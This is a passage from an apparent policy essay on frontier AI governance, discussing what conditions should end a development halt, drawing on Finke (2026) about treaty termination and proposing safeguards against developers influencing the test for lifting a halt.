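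Finally, the rule has to specify what ends a halt. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He argues that the conditions that best capture the real risk are usually the hardest to verify. He also expects companies to work towards meeting the condition whatever its purpose, and others to try to keep the limits in place after they are no longer needed. He suggests a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing. A developer would have as much reason to influence the test for lifting a halt as it had to influence the first test, so the later test also needs a registered plan, evaluators drawn by lot and a named signatory.
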